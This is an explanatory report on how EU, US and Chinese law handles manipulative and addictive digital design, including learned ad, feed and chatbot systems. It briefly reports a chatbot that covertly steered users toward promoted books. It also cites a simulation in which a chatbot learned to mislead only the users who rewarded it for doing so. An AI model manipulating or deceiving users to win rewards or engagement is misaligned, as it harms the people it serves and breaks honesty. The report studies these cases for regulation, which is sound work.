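The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has banned some manipulative systems since February 2025. Under Article 5(1)(a), a system is illegal only if it meets all of these conditions:

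- **Technique.** It uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones.
- **Distortion.** Its objective or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour. It must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision, so that they take one they would not otherwise have taken.
- **Harm.** This causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but not a manipulative technique. Companies that break either rule face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

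The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) give its non-binding interpretation of the bans. According to FPF's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis of the two provisions, the ban on manipulative techniques applies even when nobody intended to manipulate. The words "or effect" in the second condition support this reading, although the word "purposefully" seems to require intent, which would exempt most systems that discover a tactic by trial and error.

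The table applies the conditions to systems like AdLlama and the chatbot that covertly promoted certain books. The third column covers a hypothetical chatbot of the same kind that sells something more dangerous. The answers are an interpretation of the text, since no court has ruled on these examples.

| | Ad text trained on clicks | Chatbot secretly promoting a $7 book | Chatbot secretly promoting a costly loan to someone in debt |
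|---|---|---|---|
| Technique | Only if the wording deceives or manipulates | Probably | Probably |
| Distortion | Hard to show from two extra clicks per thousand showings | Probably, since 14 more people in 100 chose a promoted book than with a neutral chatbot | Probably, if it is as persuasive |
| Significant harm | Unlikely for most products | Unlikely | Quite possible |

The loan could also fall under Article 5(1)(b), because debt is part of a person's economic situation. The book chatbot is probably legal under the AI Act, even though it steered people much better than the ad text did, because getting a book they didn't much want isn't a significant harm. Under the Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, ordinary advertising that complies with other laws is not in itself harmful manipulation. FPF notes that following EU data protection law and the Digital Services Act can help a company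 show that it complies with these bans.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online platforms, which are services such as social networks and marketplaces that publish material from their users. Article 25 forbids them to design, organise or operate their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. It does not require significant harm. But *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), from the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, explains that the article excludes practices already covered by the 2005 directive or data protection law. Most tricks for selling things fall under that exclusion.

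Article 26 requires platforms to label each ad, name the advertiser and whoever paid for it, and give the main factors that determined who sees it. In the book experiment, a warning and "Sponsored" labels barely reduced the chatbot's influence, so a company could comply with Article 26 and still steer many people.

Article 27 requires platforms to set out in their terms and conditions the main parameters of their recommender systems and any options for changing them. The definition of a recommender system covers software that suggests information or determines its order or prominence. The size of the box around a hotel room clearly affects its prominence, but the choice between a photo of the pool and one of the bed may not. A platform could therefore describe how it ranks hotels and argue that it needn't mention how it picks the photos. Article 27 doesn't apply to Netflix's artwork system,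 because Netflix doesn't publish material from its users.

Article 38 requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer a version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone, such as their interests. Without it, a platform can't match presentation to each person, but it can still optimise presentation for viewers as a whole. The misleading thriller poster got the most plays across all viewers, so a service could show it to everyone who had switched profiling off.

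### The cases against TikTok and Meta

The European Commission has brought its cases about addictive design under Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act, which require the largest platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks to users' physical and mental wellbeing. It has issued preliminary findings, which set out suspected breaches and let the company respond before any final decision. If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

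The first finding came on 6 February 2026 and concerned TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalised recommendations. The European Commission said that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how often people open the app and how long minors spend on it at night (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). It also considered TikTok's screen-time tools ineffective because users can easily dismiss them. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026).

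On 10 July, the European Commission reached similar conclusions about Instagram and Facebook. In *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), it asks Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, add effective screen-time breaks and make its recommender "less engagement-oriented". Anyone can check whether autoplay is off, but it is much less clear how far a recommender has to move away from engagement to satisfy the last request.

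A further finding against TikTok, on 6 November, gave more detail about what the system learns from. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes how the feed recommends more of whatever subject a user shows interest in, which can be harmful when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. Chan (2026) reports in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* that regulators want TikTok to stop relying on viewing time and give more weight to what users explicitly ask for. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gives people direct control over what they see.

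*EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports officials as saying that this was the first case in which EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender. The officials deliberately looked at videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, because the harm they alleged came from repetition. The case is unusually relevant to learned presentation because each variant of an item may also be harmless by itself.

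The Commission's preliminary findings against TikTok and Meta over addictive design may lack a sound legal basis. In Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026), Julian Morgan argues that the authorities can punish a company only under a rule clear enough for it to have known what was expected. The DSA doesn't define addictive design or mention infinite scroll, autoplay or engagement optimisation, and a platform could hardly have worked out from "assess and mitigate systemic risks" that it must turn autoplay off. The Commission could have issued guidelines first, as it did for the protection of minors. Morgan accepts that the harm is real and thinks action is overdue. He expects court challenges and suggests that the findings are mainly useful as leverage for a negotiated redesign. In the DSA case against X, the final decision came about 17 months after the preliminary findings. At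 a similar pace, the decisions on TikTok and Meta would come in 2027 or later.

The Commission holds that the DSA makes platforms "responsible for the effects they can have on their users", as Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, put it in February. A duty defined by effects suits learning systems better than a list of forbidden features, because legislators don't have to predict what a system will learn to do. The drawback of that flexibility is the one Morgan objects to.

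### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission published its proposal for a Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. Before it can become law, the European Parliament and the member states' governments must agree on a text. The proposal would replace the 2005 directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. The Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) says this change is a legal precondition for letting the Commission enforce consumer law itself in some cases.

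Article 10 would ban interfaces that are "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or to materially distort their economic behaviour in other ways. It would apply to every trader with an online interface, which would close the gap in the DSA. For example, it would cover both a hotel chain selling rooms on its own website and a platform that lists other people's hotels. The proposal also includes a blacklist of designs that are always illegal, which the Commission could extend without new legislation. The proposal would ban false claims that a product is almost sold out, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026).

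Two less prominent provisions of the proposed EU Digital Fairness Act matter for systems that learn. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that continuing to use a service would count as a "transactional decision", so the rules on unfair influence would cover a design that keeps someone scrolling without selling them anything. The proposal also forbids conduct that undermines compliance with the new rules. If a company removed a banned countdown clock and its system then found an equally misleading substitute, that provision might apply before the Commission had updated the blacklist.

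The limits on personalisation are narrower. The proposal would ban profiling-based ads aimed at people whom the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" to be minors, and ads based on sensitive data such as health or religion. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the option preferred in the Commission's impact assessment also included a general ban on personalised ads that exploit vulnerabilities, but the article on advertising doesn't contain one. In Williams and colleagues' simulation, the chatbot learned to mislead only the users who rewarded it for doing so. An ad system that learned to do the same with adults from their clicks alone would break neither specific ban, but it could still break the general ban on manipulation.

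The proposal has a similar gap on pricing. It would forbid harmful personalised pricing based on profiling when the trader knows that the customer is a minor or vulnerable. But a system can learn to charge more to people who respond to pressure without labelling anyone as vulnerable, so the trader may never "know" that a customer is vulnerable in the sense the article requires.

Critics disagree about whether the proposal goes too far or not far enough. Before the proposal appeared, Apple, Google, TikTok and others argued that existing EU law already addressed these harms, according to EPC's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*. In *The EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act*, the law firm Freshfields warned of overlapping rules and of bans on features that users value. The Commission responds by citing a 2024 review of consumer law, which found gaps and legal uncertainty. The exclusions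 in Article 25 of the DSA are one such gap.

The dispute over "addictive design" is more fundamental. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, write that this proposal and the KIDS Act, a proposed law to protect children online, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term in their operative provisions. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, objects that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder and that the Commission has confused addiction with engagement. It asks why books and television wouldn't also count as addictive if the test is "compulsive" or "excessive" use. The Commission says its TikTok and Meta findings draw on extensive scientific research and interviews with experts in behavioural addiction. It also doesn't need a clinical diagnosis to show a risk to wellbeing under the DSA. But ITIF is right that heavy use alone doesn't show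 whether people regret a habit or enjoy it, the problem that Kleinberg and colleagues model.

Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), of the campaign group European Digital Rights, welcomes much of the proposed Digital Fairness Act in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* but thinks it leaves too much of the work to users. The proposal includes an off switch for addictive features, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Digital Fairness Act*. Academics had asked for a broader ban in the DSA Observatory's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), covering design that subjects users to a company's commercial interests at the expense of their autonomy. That ban would come closer to regulating the reward itself, but a court would struggle to decide which commercial designs remained legal.

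### Settlements, feed laws and trials in the United States

The United States has no federal equivalent of these laws. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, relies mainly on a general ban on unfair or deceptive practices and on a 2010 law about online subscriptions. In 2022, the games company Epic agreed to pay $245 million over claims that confusing buttons in *Fortnite* led players to make unwanted purchases.

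The largest case concerned Amazon's Prime subscription. In September 2025, days into a trial, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC claims that it had enrolled people without their proper consent and made it hard to cancel. Of this, $1.5 billion was for refunds and $1 billion a civil penalty. Amazon admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to give customers a clear button for declining Prime. The FTC had internal documents in which employees discussed the problem, and one employee described driving subscriptions as "a bit of a shady world".

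California's privacy regulations fit learned designs better. They treat an interface as a dark pattern if it has the effect of substantially impairing a user's choice, and the company's intent is relevant but not decisive. The rule applies to privacy choices, such as consent to the sale of personal data, so it doesn't cover most advertising.

California and New York both passed laws in 2024 that restrict "addictive feeds" for minors unless a parent consents. The laws define such a feed by its use of the viewer's data, not by what it is optimised for. A feed that showed every teenager the same headlines, chosen because they won the most clicks overall, would mostly fall outside these laws. The technology industry group NetChoice challenged California's law as a restriction on free speech. In September 2025, a federal appeals court allowed most of it to stand but blocked a requirement to hide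 the number of likes by default.

How much constitutional protection a learned feed deserves is still an open question. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that platforms' content moderation can be protected speech, but it expressly declined to address feeds whose algorithms respond solely to how users behave. A newspaper editor's choice of headline expresses a judgement, but that may not be true when a bandit algorithm picks whichever headline gets the most clicks. A company that stresses how little anyone controls that choice weakens its claim that the choice is speech.

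Juries have also begun to hear cases about addictive design. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who had used their services since childhood. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial. Her lawyers focused on design features because US law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Meta and Google said they would appeal. The same week, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million, mainly for misleading the public about child safety. TikTok has since settled a case in Alabama, and a Commission official told Martin that the settlement "does not go as deep" into the recommender as the EU's findings.

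### China's rules on recommendation algorithms

China has regulated recommendation algorithms directly since March 2022. Article 8 of its rules forbids models that induce users to become addicted or spend excessively, and requires companies to review their models, data and results regularly. Companies must offer users either an option that doesn't target their personal characteristics or a convenient way to turn recommendations off, and must let them delete the tags a service has assigned to them. Another article bans unreasonable price differences based on a customer's habits.

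These rules describe the mechanism more closely than most European or American ones, but the fines for breaking Article 8 are only 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,400 to $14,000). Regulators can also order a company to change its system or suspend updates, which is a greater threat to a large platform. Separate regulations in force since January 2024 forbid services that induce addiction in minors, and in a campaign that started in November 2024, regulators ordered platforms to check their algorithms for this and other problems.

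In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for chatbots that imitate human personalities. The draft would forbid companies from making addiction or psychological control a design goal. A company could comply with that wording by making longer conversations the goal, even if its chatbot learned to encourage dependence to prolong them.

### When nobody chose the variant

Most of the successful cases so far concern designs that somebody chose. Amazon employees' messages about how people were signing up for Prime, for example, became evidence. A system that tries a thousand headlines and keeps the best one leaves a record of how each performed, but there may be no message in which anyone proposes to mislead customers. A company that keeps showing a headline after seeing complaints rise with it is in much the same position as one whose employees warned about it, so courts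 may come to ask what the company knew from its tests rather than what it planned at the start.

Rules based on effects avoid the question of intent, but they require evidence of the effect. Suppose a label raises the share of visitors who book a room from 5% to 5.2%. If the site tests it with a million people in each group, the difference is more than six standard errors, so the site can be confident that the label caused about 2,000 extra bookings. An outside auditor who tested the label on 10,000 people in each group would have a standard error of 0.31 percentage points, larger than the effect, and would probably miss it. Even the site can't tell which 2,000 guests would not have booked without the label. A regulator can punish a practice based on its average effect, but an individual who sues usually has to show that the label changed their own decision.

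Experiments can also produce uncomfortable evidence. Martin recounts a Bloomberg report on an internal TikTok review, according to which the company had a control group of about 10% of its users from whom it withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The group included a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after seeing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. Comparing the groups could show the average effect of the changes, but not what effect they would have had on him.

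Learned systems are also hard to audit, because they show different variants to different people and may have replaced them all by the time anyone investigates. The Commission's team analysed about 20,000 TikTok videos and the company's internal documents, and said it hadn't needed the exact algorithm. That approach works for a pattern as visible as a feed full of similar videos, but it would work less well for a system that misleads one user in fifty, or one whose variants differ only in a few words.

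Another approach is to regulate what the system is rewarded for. The proposed KIDS Act would forbid platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when recommending content to children. Officials said their TikTok investigation had inspired this provision. The European Parliament had gone further and asked for a ban on engagement-based recommenders for minors, according to the Digital Fairness Act Newsletter's *European Parliament Adopts Protection of Minors Online Report*. An auditor can check a reward more easily than millions of variants, because the company has written the reward down as a formula. But "solely" is a weak condition, since a company could arguably comply by giving survey answers 1% of the weight and engagement the other 99%.

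Under Article 40 of the DSA, regulators can require the largest platforms to explain the design, logic and testing of their algorithms. If a platform randomises some of its choices and logs the probabilities, as Netflix does, investigators could use inverse propensity scoring to estimate how a variant affected refunds, complaints or cancellations without running a new experiment. They couldn't do this with logs from a system like Target's, and Article 40 doesn't require platforms to randomise.
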